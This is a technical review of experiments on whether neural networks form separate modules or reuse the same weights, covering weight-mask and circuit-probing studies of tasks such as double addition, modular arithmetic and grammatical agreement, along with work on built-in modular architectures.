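The clearest image result came from the Inside-Number task, where all three ResNet50s appeared to keep the two subroutines in separate weights. Lepori and colleagues measured how much the masks overlapped in one of these models. Three masks for "inside" overlapped almost perfectly, with an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer. Three masks for "number" overlapped much less, with IoUs of 0.13 to 0.52. Lepori and colleagues then compared the weights that all three "inside" masks kept with the weights that all three "number" masks kept. These two sets had an overlap of 0.03 to 0.32, lower in every layer than the overlap within either subroutine.

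Part of that gap comes from how IoU is calculated, since a small set can't have a high IoU with a much larger one. The "inside" masks kept about 5 million weights each. The "number" masks kept about 3 million each, and they agreed so little that all three shared far fewer weights than that. Deleting the two subroutines gave stronger evidence that this network separates them.

In the language experiments on agreement, the subject was always the second word of the sentence, so a network could check its number by looking at one fixed position. Lepori and colleagues accept this, because they claim only that the subroutines are separate, not that the network computes them in any particular way. But both subroutines check grammatical number, one at the subject and the other at the verb. The separate subnetworks might compute two specialized functions, or something closer to one function learned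 twice for two places in the sentence. English marks number differently on nouns and verbs, so the two could never be exact copies, and the masks can't show how much of the separation comes from that difference.

### What pretraining changes

Lepori and colleagues repeated the experiments with pretrained networks. BERT-Small started from weights that other researchers had trained on ordinary text. ResNet50 first learned, without labels, to recognize altered versions of the same image as related. The mask search found modular subnetworks more reliably in pretrained language models than in those trained from scratch, and its results varied less between runs. Pretraining made no clear difference for image models.

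This may have more to do with the variety of the pretraining data than with the difference between language and vision. BERT-Small learned from text containing many kinds of sentence, and checking grammatical number helps with a large share of them. ResNet50 was pretrained on images from the same three tasks it then had to solve. A network would be more likely to compute a subroutine separately if it used it for many purposes than if it only ever used it as half of a rule. Testing that explanation would require pretraining an image network on a much broader collection of pictures.

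None of these experiments tested new combinations of the subroutines. The test images and sentences were of the same kinds as the training data. Lepori and colleagues treat structure and generalization as separate questions. In their example, a compositional system represents colour and shape separately but assigns blue a very low probability, so it misclassifies a blue circle as red. They leave the relationship between structural compositionality and generalization to future work.

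### Intermediate variables in Transformers

Lepori and colleagues used circuit probing, the later method that masks neurons within one Transformer block, to look for individual variables. They trained a small Transformer on two tasks at once. Each input contained a task marker and three numbers, a, b and c, each between 0 and 112. The answer to the first task depended on a mod 29 and b mod 31, and the answer to the second depended on a mod 29 and c mod 23. The tasks therefore shared one variable, a mod 29, and each had another of its own.

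Deleting the neurons for the shared variable reduced accuracy to about 4% on both tasks, whichever task the mask was trained on. Deleting the neurons for the remainder of b reduced accuracy to 3.2% on the first task and 28.1% on the second, which doesn't use b. Deleting the neurons for the remainder of c reduced it to 4.8% on the second task and 48% on the first. Each of these last two deletions did more harm to the task that used the variable, but the other task also lost much of its accuracy, as in the FNN that kept 69% of its multiplication. The overlap was also larger than these accuracies reflect, because the neurons for b and c differed in only one of the attention block's weight matrices, and Lepori and colleagues restricted the deletions to that matrix.

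The shared variable is a case of the same computation serving two tasks, and they describe it as reusable. But it is an easy case, because the number *a* arrives at the same position in both tasks, and Csordás and colleagues already claim that tasks share weights when they share inputs. A harder test would put *a* at different positions in the two tasks.

An older technique, amnesic probing, revealed none of this structure. It erases everything a linear classifier could use to recover a variable. Erasing any one of the variables reduced accuracy on both tasks to below 5%. A failure to find modules may therefore result from a method that is not selective enough.

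Circuit probing can also identify which of several possible algorithms a network uses. Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer to compute the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. The network could square both numbers and subtract, or multiply a + b by a − b. They found neurons that computed the squares almost perfectly and none that computed the sum or the difference. Other methods of analysis gave the same answer.

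A similar network learned a² + b, again keeping the remainder. It first memorized its training examples. Its accuracy on new problems rose slowly for 10,000 passes through the training data and then quickly, reaching nearly 100% by pass 17,500. But before pass 10,000, a classifier that used the output of the neurons for a² could already identify a² more than 90% of the time. A specialized subnetwork can therefore exist well before it is evident from the network's answers.

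Lepori and colleagues looked for neurons in language models that compute whether a noun is singular or plural, which a model needs to know to choose between "is" and "are" or "himself" and "themselves". In GPT2-Small, they found such neurons in the attention block of the sixth layer. Deleting them made the model much worse at both kinds of agreement, while deleting equally many random neurons from the rest of the block made no difference. Deleting the first set also made the model much worse on sentences with two distracting nouns, although they had trained the mask only on sentences with one, so the model appears to use the same neurons for both kinds of sentence.

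In the larger GPT2-Medium, they got similar results for reflexive pronouns but found no subnetwork for subject-verb agreement. They caution that circuit probing can provide evidence that a model computes something but can't yet establish that it doesn't, because the search examines one block at a time and a model could spread the computation over several.

### Networks built in two halves

The studies described so far looked for divisions in networks that weren't built with any. Béna and Goodman instead built toy networks from two halves with a limited number of connections between them, and tested whether different functions end up in different halves. If a divided structure were enough to produce specialization, engineers could obtain modules just by building networks in parts.

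In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that a modular structure doesn't in general guarantee specialization, by any of the several measures they used. Specialization emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and it was more likely when the network had very limited resources. Several variations of the architecture gave qualitatively similar results. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear networks, also starts from the point that an architecture can guarantee modules without guaranteeing that they specialize.

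The condition about separable features fits the arithmetic experiment quite well. The flag specifies which operation the FNN must perform on each example, and addition and multiplication require different calculations, yet the separation was partial. In the Inside-Contact task, the input doesn't specify which property to check, and both properties depend on where the outlines of the same two shapes lie. That may be why ResNet50 showed no clear modules there, although Lepori and colleagues didn't investigate the reason.

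The condition about resources seems to conflict with Csordás and colleagues' finding that networks too small for their task share more weights. The two results may concern different limits. An undivided network that runs out of weights has to use some of them for both functions. In a network with two halves, the connections between them can also be scarce, which makes it harder for one half to work on information that only the other half receives. Resource constraints could therefore push towards sharing or specialization, depending on which resource is short. Restricting the connections between a network's parts would do more to make it modular than shrinking the parts.

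Béna and Goodman also found that specialization changes over time, depending on when information flows between the halves and how much can pass at once. They conclude that a static notion of specialization is probably too simple for systems that deal with real-world complexity. Weight masks are static in the same way. In the LSTM that added and multiplied, the same mask applied at all three time steps, so a weight that helped with addition only at the first step and with multiplication only at the last would be kept by both masks and count as shared. Some of the entanglement in the LSTM may be of this kind. One way to test this would be to let the masks differ between time steps.

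## Reuse: the same function learned twice

In the addition and multiplication task, two different functions used the same input and output units. To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues had the network perform the same function twice, with separate input and output units for each use. The network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, each between 0 and 99, and must output the last two digits of a+b and of c+d. For 12, 45, 75 and 85, the correct outputs are 57 and 60.

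### The double-addition experiment

Each digit again has ten units, one of which is on, so the network has 80 input units and 40 output units. The weights that read a and b are therefore different from those that read c and d, and the two sums leave through different weights. Csordás and colleagues chose separate units because a function inside a larger computation may have to take its inputs from several places. This design favours two adders from the start, but they expected the network to learn only one. Both sums need the same operation on numbers from the same range, and they assumed that routing a number to an existing adder would be easier to learn than addition itself.

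An FNN can't use one adder for both sums in a single pass, so the researchers ran the network twice on each problem, each time giving it one pair of numbers and replacing the other pair with zeros.

They tested the LSTM in two settings, both with six time steps. In the first, it received all four numbers at every step and answered after the last, so it could do the additions in any order or at the same time. In the second, called "forced", it received only a and b for three steps and gave the first answer, then only c and d for three steps and gave the second. They did not clear its memory in between. The forced LSTM had nothing to gain from working on both sums at once, and could have applied the same weights to each pair in turn.

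After training, Csordás and colleagues froze the weights and trained one mask on a+b (pair 1) and another on c+d (pair 2). The two masks had few weights in common in any of the networks. These are the average accuracies, in percent, over ten runs:

| Network | Test problems | Whole network | Only pair 1 weights | Pair 1 weights deleted | Only pair 2 weights | Pair 2 weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
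| FNN | Pair 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 92 |
| FNN | Pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 94 | 100 | 21 |
| LSTM | Pair 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 99 |
| LSTM | Pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| LSTM (forced) | Pair 1 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 99 |
| LSTM (forced) | Pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 96 | 100 | 3 |

Each sum has 100 possible answers, so guessing gives 1% accuracy. Every network scored at this level on pair 2 when it kept only the weights for pair 1, and vice versa. A network with a single adder would produce the same scores, so they don't show that the network learned two adders. The mask for a+b deletes the weights that read c and d and those that lead to the second answer, because a+b doesn't need them. Without those weights, c+d fails even if the adder is intact.

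With the weights for a+b deleted, the FNN still got 94% of the c+d problems right, the LSTM 100% and the forced LSTM 96%, so all three networks must have had other weights that could add c and d. This is evidence against reuse, because with a single adder the deletion would have ruined c+d as well. Deleting the weights for c+d also left a+b almost intact.

Accuracy on the deleted pair was bound to drop, since the deletion also removes the weights that take its numbers as input. The two LSTMs fell to between 2% and 4%. The FNN fell only to about 20%, and its runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 12.7 percentage points for pair 1. Some FNNs could still solve a fair number of a+b problems without any of the weights identified by the mask as sufficient for a+b, so the FNN apparently had more than one way to add the same pair.

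### Could the masks have missed a shared adder?

If the method tended to return different weights every time, measured sharing would be low for any network. To rule this out, Csordás and colleagues built an FNN that was certain to reuse its adder. They trained it as before, then copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other. A 3 in the tens place of c now produced the same signals as a 3 in the tens place of a, so the hidden layers had to process both pairs the same way.

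They then trained the two masks again, and this time the masks shared the hidden layers almost perfectly. The first and last layers still had no overlap, because the copied weights were equal in value but sat in different places. The masks can therefore find a shared adder when there is one. The test is easy, though, because the sharing is total, and it doesn't establish how well the masks would measure partial sharing.

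The edit also shows that the FNN could have reused its adder, although training produced a different solution. The network has four hidden layers of 2,000 units and about 12 million weights. Copying 120,000 of them, about 1%, is enough to send both pairs through the same hidden weights.

Csordás and colleagues ran this control only on the FNN. The LSTM would have needed further changes to stop the two sums from interfering with each other in its memory.

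### Separation in the hidden layers

The two pairs can't share weights in the first and last layers, so perhaps the deletions reveal nothing beyond that. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated them in the hidden layers alone. In the input and output layers they used a mask trained on the full task, which keeps the connections that both sums need. The accuracies, again in percent, were:

| Network | Test problems | Hidden weights for pair 1 deleted | Hidden weights for pair 2 deleted |
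|---|---|---|---|
| FNN | Pair 1 | 7 | 63 |
| FNN | Pair 2 | 62 | 8 |
| LSTM | Pair 1 | 16 | 99 |
| LSTM | Pair 2 | 97 | 16 |
| LSTM (forced) | Pair 1 | 25 | 76 |
| LSTM (forced) | Pair 2 | 94 | 42 |

The pattern is the same as before, so the separation extends into the hidden layers. But it is less complete there, especially in the FNN, which gets only 62% of the c+d problems right after losing the hidden weights for a+b.

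The drop from 94% to 62% must come from removing some of the connections into and out of the hidden layers, not from hidden weights shared by the two sums. Both experiments delete the same hidden weights and differ only in the input and output layers. In the first, the FNN kept every input weight for c and d, because the mask for a+b used none of them. In the second, it kept only those that the mask for the full task had retained.

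The forced LSTM gives the weakest evidence that a network learned the same function twice. With the hidden weights for c+d deleted, it still got 42% of the c+d problems right, and its accuracy on a+b fell to 76%. Csordás and colleagues report no difference between the two LSTM settings, which holds for the first table but not for this one. Reuse would also have been easiest in the forced setting, because the network handles one pair at a time. Some of the 42% may come from the a+b adder helping to compute c+d, but it may equally come from spare weights that neither mask kept.

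### More than two adders

In a further variation, the researchers deleted the hidden weights for one pair but left the input and output layers unmasked. The network still got around 90% right on both pairs, though they had expected it to fail on the pair whose weights they deleted.

In three tests of the FNN on a+b, the researchers deleted the same hidden weights for a+b but kept different input and output weights. Accuracy was 20% when they kept only the input and output weights outside the mask for a+b, 7% when they kept only those in the mask for the full task, and about 90% when they kept all of them. So the remaining hidden weights can add a and b quite well, but they need connections from both groups to receive the numbers and deliver the answer.

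Csordás and colleagues conclude that the network seems to contain an ensemble of subnetworks, each able to solve the problem with good accuracy. They say the cause is unclear and leave it to future research. The conclusion fits their earlier suspicion that the large FNN combines several pathways, which they raised when masking only its early layers reduced its accuracy.

The phrase "the module for pair 1" is misleading because the mask finds one set of weights that can add a and b, and the network may have others. The penalty on every weight favors a small set, so if the network has two adders for the same pair, the mask will tend to keep one and delete the other. The penalty for the FNN was four times as strong here as in the addition and multiplication task, which would make the mask more likely to remove a spare adder. The mask can't be used to tell how many adders the network has, or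 whether the intact network relies on the one it kept.

The result is also consistent with reuse. Deleting the hidden weights for a+b leaves the adder for c+d in place. If the a and b inputs can reach that adder through the unmasked connections, the network might still use it to compute a+b. Deleting the hidden weights of both masks while leaving the outer layers intact would distinguish the two explanations. If the network could still add, it would have a third adder; if it couldn't, each known adder must have handled both sums when the other was deleted. Csordás and colleagues don't report this test.

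I think spare adders are the more likely explanation for most of the 90%. Borrowing would require the adder for c+d to process numbers that arrive through the weights for a and b, and to send its result to that pair's output units. Nothing in the task trains it to do either. But both explanations could be true, and even a weak form of borrowing would soften the claim that the network has no reuse.

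Researchers have also found redundant solutions without using weight masks. The post *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks* describes an image network trained on pictures that each blended a handwritten digit with a pattern of random squares. The digit and the pattern always had the same label, so either one was enough to classify the picture. The network reached about 95% accuracy on the blended pictures and more than 50% on digits alone and on patterns alone, compared with 10% for guessing. It had learned both solutions, although neither worked as well alone as the two did together.

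The same post reports a closer parallel in a network trained on modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number as the double-addition task does at 100. The network had several parallel circuits for the same sum, each representing numbers as points on a circle. When the researchers pushed the weights steadily away from their trained values, one circuit eventually broke while the others kept their shape. Such circuits are not exact copies, since each arranges the numbers differently around its circle. Still, a single addition task can evidently produce several partly independent adders, so an FNN with spare adders for a+b would not be unusual.

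If the network contains several adders, the search may have found different ones for a+b and c+d. Training two masks on the same pair would test this. If those masks overlapped as little as the masks for different pairs, the low sharing would be due more to the search than to the network. Csordás and colleagues report such a comparison only for their CIFAR-10 networks, not for double addition.

However, the network with the copied weights nearly provides the missing check. Its hidden layers handle a+b and c+d as the same problem, so training the two masks amounts to searching for one adder twice, and both searches found almost the same weights. These hidden layers come from an ordinary trained FNN, so they still contain any redundant adders it had. The search therefore doesn't choose between redundant adders at random. When the masks for a+b and c+d differ in the unedited network, the difference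 must come from how the two pairs enter and leave the hidden layers.

It is still unclear how much the intact network keeps the two sums apart. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, measured this kind of separation without deleting anything. They trained small networks on a task with two independent halves, where two outputs depended only on the first two inputs and two others only on the last two. For each input and output, they multiplied the sizes of the weights along every path between them and added up the products. In networks with one hidden layer, the paths within each half were significantly stronger than those that crossed between halves. This was not true of networks with two or three hidden layers, although they solved the task perfectly.

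Their networks had at most 48 units per layer, and the measure counts strong paths whose effects cancel out, so this doesn't refute the mask results. But a mask finds a separate route that is enough to compute a sum, and such a route can coexist with many connections between the two halves. The double-addition result is good evidence that the FNN can add either pair without the weights selected for the other, but weaker evidence that it handles the pairs independently in normal operation.

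### The effect of network size

A network needs extra weights to learn addition more than once, so its size should affect how much it shares. Csordás and colleagues measured this effect in the addition and multiplication task, using FNNs whose largest layers ranged from 400 to 4,000 units. Since networks that are too small share more, they recommend making the network large enough before drawing conclusions about why it shares.

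The recommendation is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether networks share weights between functions because the functions are similar, since a network with too little capacity has to share weights whatever the functions are. But it also means that the double-addition experiment tests for reuse where the network has little need for it. The FNN had 12 million weights for two tables of 10,000 sums each, which is enough for two adders and, on the evidence above, for more. Csordás and colleagues don't report how much the masks for a+b and c+d overlap in networks of different sizes, so we can't tell whether a much smaller FNN would have learned one adder and used it for both.

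Patil and colleagues varied the size, but studied a different kind of reuse. In a footnote, they distinguish reusing an operation, such as AND, on different inputs from reusing a result that the network has already computed. They accept Csordás and colleagues' claim that a network has to relearn an operation for new inputs, and study the reuse of results instead. This should be much easier, because the network doesn't have to route data from a new place to an existing module.

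Patil and colleagues used a task with four inputs and 16 outputs. The inputs determined three intermediate values, which determined two more, each used by eight outputs. A network with hidden layers of three and two units could learn the task, but wider networks spread the two values over nearly all their units. The number of hidden units that accounted for 90% of the total path strength to the outputs rose with the width and stayed close to the full width of each layer.

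Patil and colleagues then removed the weakest connections, retrained the network, and repeated this until its accuracy began to fall. In most trials the second hidden layer shrank to two units that all the outputs reused, but the first layer kept more than the three it needed. Both layers reached the right structure only when the researchers removed whole units before removing connections. Their measure is again based on connection strength and doesn't test what the units compute. Even so, the results, like those on size, suggest that ordinary training does little to make networks compact and that limiting their capacity can produce reuse.

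### Shuffled digits

Csordás and colleagues also tested reuse in a network that learns several tasks one after another. They used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each new task, they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. The shuffled images look like noise to a person but contain the same information.

A network that has learned the first task can solve the next by changing only its first layer. Suppose the shuffle moves the contents of pixel 5 to pixel 300. If the new first layer gives pixel 300 the weights that pixel 5 had, and does the same for every other pixel, the later layers receive the same signals as before and need no changes to classify the digits. The ideal solution therefore reuses 100% of the weights after the first layer.

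Unlike in the double addition experiment, the network learned its weights and its mask at the same time. After it learned a task, the researchers froze the weights that the mask had kept, reset the others to random values and trained a new mask for the next task. The new mask could include both frozen and free weights. The first layer was never frozen and started afresh for each task, so earlier tasks couldn't use up the weights needed to undo a new shuffle. In practice a network wouldn't have this advantage, so Csordás and colleagues regard the transfer they measured as an upper bound.

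The network was trained on 11 tasks, each a different shuffle of the input. As long as the network had free weights, the tasks shared less than 20% of their weights, and sharing rose only when a layer filled up. This happened first in the last layer, which is the smallest. The hidden layers have 800, 800 and 64 units and there are ten possible digits, so the last layer has only 640 weights, compared with 640,000 between the first two hidden layers.

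Another version of the experiment biased the new mask toward weights that the previous task had used. Those weights started with a probability of 0.88 of being in the mask, and unused weights started with 0.5 or 0.27. Sharing in the later layers rose substantially, and it rose more with 0.27. Csordás and colleagues point out that this isn't a general remedy, because researchers usually don't know in advance which weights a new task should reuse.

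That such a mild push worked shows that training could reach a solution with much more sharing, though it did so from one starting point and not from another. The objective also doesn't favour the old weights, because the penalty depends on how likely the mask is to keep a weight and is the same for frozen and new weights. In the standard version, then, the only incentive for reuse was that it might reduce the amount of learning needed, and that benefit was evidently too small to matter while free weights were available.

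Csordás and colleagues call relearning the same function redundant and wasteful of data. The overlap clearly shows the redundancy, but they report only how many weights the tasks shared, not how many examples each task needed or how accurately the network solved it. A network with more reuse would plausibly have learned later shuffles from fewer examples, but the experiment doesn't measure this. The experiment also has no counterpart to the deletion tests, and its conclusion rests on counting shared weights. The researchers otherwise avoid this method, but the gap between 20% and 100% is wide enough to justify it here.

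### Shared units or shared functions

The masks for the two additions in the double-addition task overlapped little anywhere, even though both additions are the same function. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped considerably in the input and output layers, where the two operations used the same units. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends mostly on where a function's inputs and outputs are, and hardly at all on what the function does. Deletion experiments support this, since deleting the FNN's addition weights damaged multiplication far more than deleting the weights for one sum damaged the other sum.

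Later work on other networks is broadly consistent with the part about inputs. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) presented a software library for finding subnetworks and tested it on a small two-layer Transformer trained on addition and multiplication. The masks for the two operations overlapped almost entirely in the first layer's feedforward block, which processes each position separately, but very little in the second layer's. This is more an illustration than a replication, because it covers one network and includes no deletion tests. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the double-addition experiment.

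Shi and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which the functions share their inputs but not their outputs. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units to compute a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b) from the same two numbers, with separate output units for each function. They then silenced one weight at a time and measured how much each of the five answers changed. They assigned each weight to every function for which its effect was in the top quarter of its layer. Weights near the input tended to matter for several functions, and weights near the output for only one or a few. This is what one would expect if functions share weights near shared inputs and use separate weights near separate outputs.

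But Shi and colleagues had penalized large weights during training, and without that penalty the pattern mostly disappeared. They scored each layer by how much its weights' influence was concentrated on a single function. With a strong penalty, the deepest hidden layer had a median score of 0.883, and the first layer was much less specialized. With no penalty, the first layer scored 0.278 and the deepest 0.277. Separate outputs alone did not separate the functions in this network, so the location of the units can't be the whole explanation.

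The shuffled-digit results also fit poorly with the shared-output explanation. Every shuffle used the same ten output units, so the last layer should have been shared from the start. Instead, sharing in that layer rose when the free weights ran out. The freezing procedure may be responsible, because new tasks could change only the free weights and so would tend to rely on them. Either way, the experiment supports the finding that networks relearn functions, but not that explanation.

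The two arithmetic tasks differ in two ways at once, which is a more basic weakness of the comparison. One task has different functions and shared units, while the other has the same function and separate units. The FNN's masks also had different penalties in the two tasks, which affects how many weights they keep and therefore how much they overlap. The LSTM's penalty was the same in both, so its comparison is cleaner. The network with copied weights helps with one of the missing combinations, because the same function receives identical signals from both pairs. In that network, the sharing became almost complete.

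The other missing combination is a network that adds a and b but multiplies c and d, with separate units for each pair. If its two masks overlapped as little as those for a+b and c+d, then learning the same function twice would have led to no more sharing than learning two unrelated functions. If they overlapped even less, similarity would matter, and the double-addition network would have a little of the reuse that Csordás and colleagues were looking for. They claim that similarity hardly matters, but they don't report this experiment, and the comparison they rely on can't isolate the effect of similarity.

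## Why an ordinary network learns the same operation twice

The feedforward network in the double-addition task could have added both pairs of numbers with one adder. Copying about 1% of its weights was enough to make it do so, but training produced separate adders. Csordás and colleagues suspect that routing is the obstacle. To add c and d with the adder it uses for a and b, the network would have to bring c and d to the same weights and then send their sum to different output units.

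### Routing and transforming with the same weights

A program can pass new numbers to an addition routine without changing them. An ordinary network has no separate channel for passing data. Only weights connect one layer to the next, and each unit receives a weighted mixture of the signals from the layer before. Weights can move data unchanged, for instance if each unit copies exactly one unit of the previous layer, but few of the possible weight settings do this. Csordás and colleagues argue that such weights are hard to learn, and that ordinary training has no bias towards separating the movement of data from its transformation.

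The double-addition network makes the argument concrete. The derivation below is an illustration and doesn't come from their paper.

Let x₁ stand for the 40 input units that hold a and b, and x₂ for the 40 that hold c and d. The weights from x₁ to the 2,000 units of the first hidden layer form a block A, and the weights from x₂ form a block B. Each block has 80,000 weights. Leaving aside the constant that each unit adds, the first hidden layer receives

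A x₁ + B x₂

The network processes one pair at a time and sets the other to zero, so the layer receives A x₁ in one run and B x₂ in the other. Both runs then pass through the same hidden weights, H, but each sum has its own output weights, C for a+b and D for c+d.

Suppose H contains an adder that works on the signals from A. It can add c and d only if B delivers them in the same code, so that the numbers 34 and 27 produce nearly the same activity in the hidden layer whether they arrive as a and b or as c and d. The simplest way is for B to equal A, as it did after the researchers copied the weights. Some of the hidden layers could instead translate one code into the other, but they would have to leave the signals from a and b unchanged.

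Training starts from random weights, so A and B begin with unrelated codes. A hidden unit is active when its total input is positive, and any given input activates about half the units. If 34 and 27 activate about 1,000 units through A, they also activate about 1,000 through B, but only about 500 units belong to both groups, the same overlap as for two unrelated inputs.

The training error has two parts,

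L = L₁(A, H, C) + L₂(B, H, D)

and plain gradient descent changes the two blocks by

ΔA = −η δ₁ x₁ᵀ and ΔB = −η δ₂ x₂ᵀ

where η is the learning rate, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the error signals that reach the first hidden layer in the two runs. While the network processes a and b, x₂ is zero, so B receives no correction, however large the error. A problem about c and d likewise changes nothing in A. No part of L measures the difference between the blocks. A network in which B equals A and a network with two adders can both get every sum right, so both have an error near zero, and nothing in L pushes training from one to the other.

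The blocks do influence each other through H. The signal δ₂ travels back through the hidden weights, so if H already contained a working adder, B could reduce its error by learning the code that the adder can process. But neither adder exists when training starts, and H can adapt to B's code just as B can adapt to H.

### Hard to learn, or merely unrewarded

Csordás and colleagues call the routing structure hard to learn, but their experiments show only that networks don't learn it. Another possible reason, which fits the derivation, is that matching the two codes brings no benefit.

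Their experiment with shuffled digits is weak evidence for this. The network could have reused its trained layers by relearning only the first layer, but it mostly used new weights. Sharing rose substantially when the researchers strongly biased the starting mask towards the old weights. The first layer still had to learn to undo each new shuffle, so training can apparently find a way to reuse trained layers when biased towards them. But the result doesn't show how hard that is without such a strong bias. A better test would train the FNN on a+b alone, freeze the hidden weights, and then train only B and D on c+d. Success would mean that gradient descent can learn to route when it has no alternative.

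A penalty that grows with the total size of the weights would favor sharing, because a second adder would add about as much to the penalty as the first, and a network with one adder would have a lower loss. But the network gets this benefit only once B has the right code and the second adder is gone. Gradient descent takes small steps that mostly have to reduce the loss, and a network halfway between the two solutions may well have a higher loss than one with two working adders.

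Shi and colleagues compared penalties on each weight's size raised to the power 0.5, 1 or 2. The first two, which can push weights all the way to zero, led to compact subnetworks that stayed accurate on their own functions. The squared penalty led to much larger, less accurate ones. The researchers also connected the extracted subnetworks along different pathways and reproduced a composite function that the network had learned, without retraining it or changing any weight values. Parts of a trained network can therefore work in a new arrangement, but the researchers supplied the routing, just as Csordás and colleagues did when they copied the weights. All five functions also took the same two numbers as input, so the experiment couldn't test whether a penalty would make a network reuse an operation on inputs from elsewhere.

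### What attention can and can't route

If missing routing is the problem, Transformers should have less of it, because attention moves data. At position i in the sequence, an attention head computes

α₁ V x₁ + α₂ V x₂ + … + αₙ V xₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are now the vectors at the n positions, V is a block of weights that is the same for all of them, and the numbers α, which the network calculates afresh for every input, determine how much position i takes from each. Changing the source of the data requires no new weights. In the FNN, by contrast, c and d had to enter through a block of their own.

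A network can compute a×b + c×d with one multiplier when each number has its own position. The first layer can copy a to the position of b and c to the position of d. The feedforward block then applies the same multiplier at both positions, and a later layer adds the products.

In a×b×c, the second multiplication uses the result of the first, so it must happen in a later layer with its own weights, and training cannot merge the two multipliers. If all the numbers are digits, the multiplier in the first layer learns from first factors between 0 and 9, while the one in the next layer has to handle first factors up to 81, and neither learns from the other's examples. The architecture causes this duplication, whereas in the FNN a shared solution existed and training did not find it.

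Transformers whose layers share weights avoid this constraint, but Csordás and colleagues doubt that sharing is enough. Attention delivers whole vectors to a processing block's input but doesn't control the paths inside it. If an adder and a multiplier form within the block, attention can't send the adder's result directly to the multiplier. The block also isn't limited to one function per step, so it could learn a×b×c as a single operation.

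Another difficulty is how much information a vector should hold. To sort pairs of numbers by their first element, for example, a network has to read one element but move the whole pair. In the double-addition task, all four numbers arrive in a single vector. Each attention head has its own V, so one head could pick out a and b and another c and d. But both heads would have to output the numbers in the same code, which is the problem of A and B again.

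These arguments rest on the architecture, since Csordás and colleagues ran the double-addition task only on FNNs and LSTMs. The LSTM that received one pair at a time applied the same weights at every time step, but it seems to have kept largely separate adders, because it still got 96% of the c+d problems right after losing the weights for a+b. Applying the same weights repeatedly makes reuse possible but doesn't ensure it. A Transformer could also learn separate adders, because the vector for a number usually carries information about its position, and the feedforward block could respond to that.

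### Dividing the network in advance

Engineers can also build the modules themselves. Routing networks, for example, consist of ready-made blocks and a mechanism that chooses which block to apply next. Csordás and colleagues think these networks would still duplicate operations. The blocks pass each other a single fixed-size vector that contains every variable, so a block that adds two numbers in one part of the vector can't add two numbers in another part. The network would need a second adding block for those.

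Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, give a mathematical account of when built-in modules learn what they are supposed to. In their example, an agent looks for one of eight objects, each of which is large or small, square or circle, and red or blue. The input gives each feature as +1 or −1 and has eight more units, one for each object. The output likewise has some units that each depend on a single feature and others that each belong to a single object.

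The network can work out an output that depends on shape in two ways. It can read the shape feature, or it can memorize the shape of each marked object. Jarvis and colleagues call the mapping systematic if the feature outputs depend only on the features and the features affect no other outputs. A systematic network needs only three examples if none is redundant. Three randomly chosen objects are enough 57% of the time, four are enough 91% of the time, and five are always enough. A network that relies on the object units has to see all eight objects.

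They then prove that a dense network, in which every input can reach every output through the same hidden layer, never learns the systematic mapping, however many features and object units there are. The proof assumes a linear network, whose units only add up weighted signals, with one hidden layer that has at least as many units as there are objects. The network starts from small random weights, and gradient descent with a small learning rate reduces its squared error.

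The proof relies on such networks learning in stages. Each stage links a pattern in the input to a pattern in the output, and correlations in the data determine both patterns. An object's shape feature always agrees with the unit that marks the object, so both belong to the same pattern, and the network learns to use both.

The formulas also imply how much the network relies on the object units after it has trained on all the objects. With n features and one set of object units of strength r, those units supply r²/(r² + 2ⁿ) of the answer for a feature. With three features, this share is 1/9 when r = 1 and 1/3 when r = 2. With ten features and r = 1, it is 1/1,025. "Never systematic" therefore means that the share is never exactly zero, though it can be tiny. The object units matter more when training data are scarce. In a simulation with r = 2, a network trained on three of the eight objects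 generalized badly even on the outputs that depended only on features, whereas three examples were enough for a network without object units.

Jarvis and colleagues then divided the hidden layer into two modules, one for the feature outputs and one for the object outputs. The feature outputs continued to depend on the object units as long as both modules could read those units. The mapping became systematic only when one module received just the features and produced just the feature outputs. A feature module that also handles even some of the object outputs behaves like the dense network. So a module specializes when the designer has already made the correct division, and Jarvis and colleagues leave open how a network could find that division.

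They checked the prediction in a nonlinear network that read three handwritten digits placed side by side. It output the individual digits through 30 units and the whole number, from 0 to 999, through 1,000 units. With shared filters, the error on the digits could not settle until the error on the whole numbers was low enough. With two separate sets of filters, the digit output generalized almost perfectly. The whole-number output didn't generalize well in either network.

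None of these tasks requires the same operation in two places, so the theorem doesn't directly explain the two adders. It does support the broader idea that gradient descent follows correlations in the data, even when a solution that would generalize better is available. Its remedy wouldn't help with reuse, because a complete division between the two pairs in the double-addition task would give the network two adders by design.

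### Letting training choose the modules

Designers can also provide several modules and let training divide the inputs among them. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on data with known rules. In the simplest version, each example contained two random numbers and a label for one of several rules, each a different weighted sum of the numbers. They made similar tasks for attention and recurrent networks, varied the number of rules from 2 to 32, and trained about 20,000 models.

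Each modular network had as many modules as rules. Every module produced an answer and a confidence score, and the network averaged the answers, weighted by the scores. Only the error on the task trained the scores. The researchers compared this network with three others: a single large (monolithic) network, a modular one that chose its modules from the rule label alone, and an oracle in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule.

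The oracle performed best in 61.4% of the experiments, the network that chose by label in 20.5%, the monolithic network in 10.8% and the plain modular network in 7.3%. The plain modular network beat the monolithic one 59.6% of the time, mostly by a small margin. Given enough capacity, the plain modular network can compute anything that the oracle can, so it could have specialized perfectly, but training didn't produce that solution.

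Modular networks often collapsed, with some modules doing almost nothing while others handled several rules. In one network with four rules, one module was never active and another covered two rules. Collapse became worse as the number of rules grew, and it also affected the networks that could choose modules only by the rule label. Specialization helped most when there were many rules. With few rules, monolithic networks often did as well as modular ones and sometimes better.

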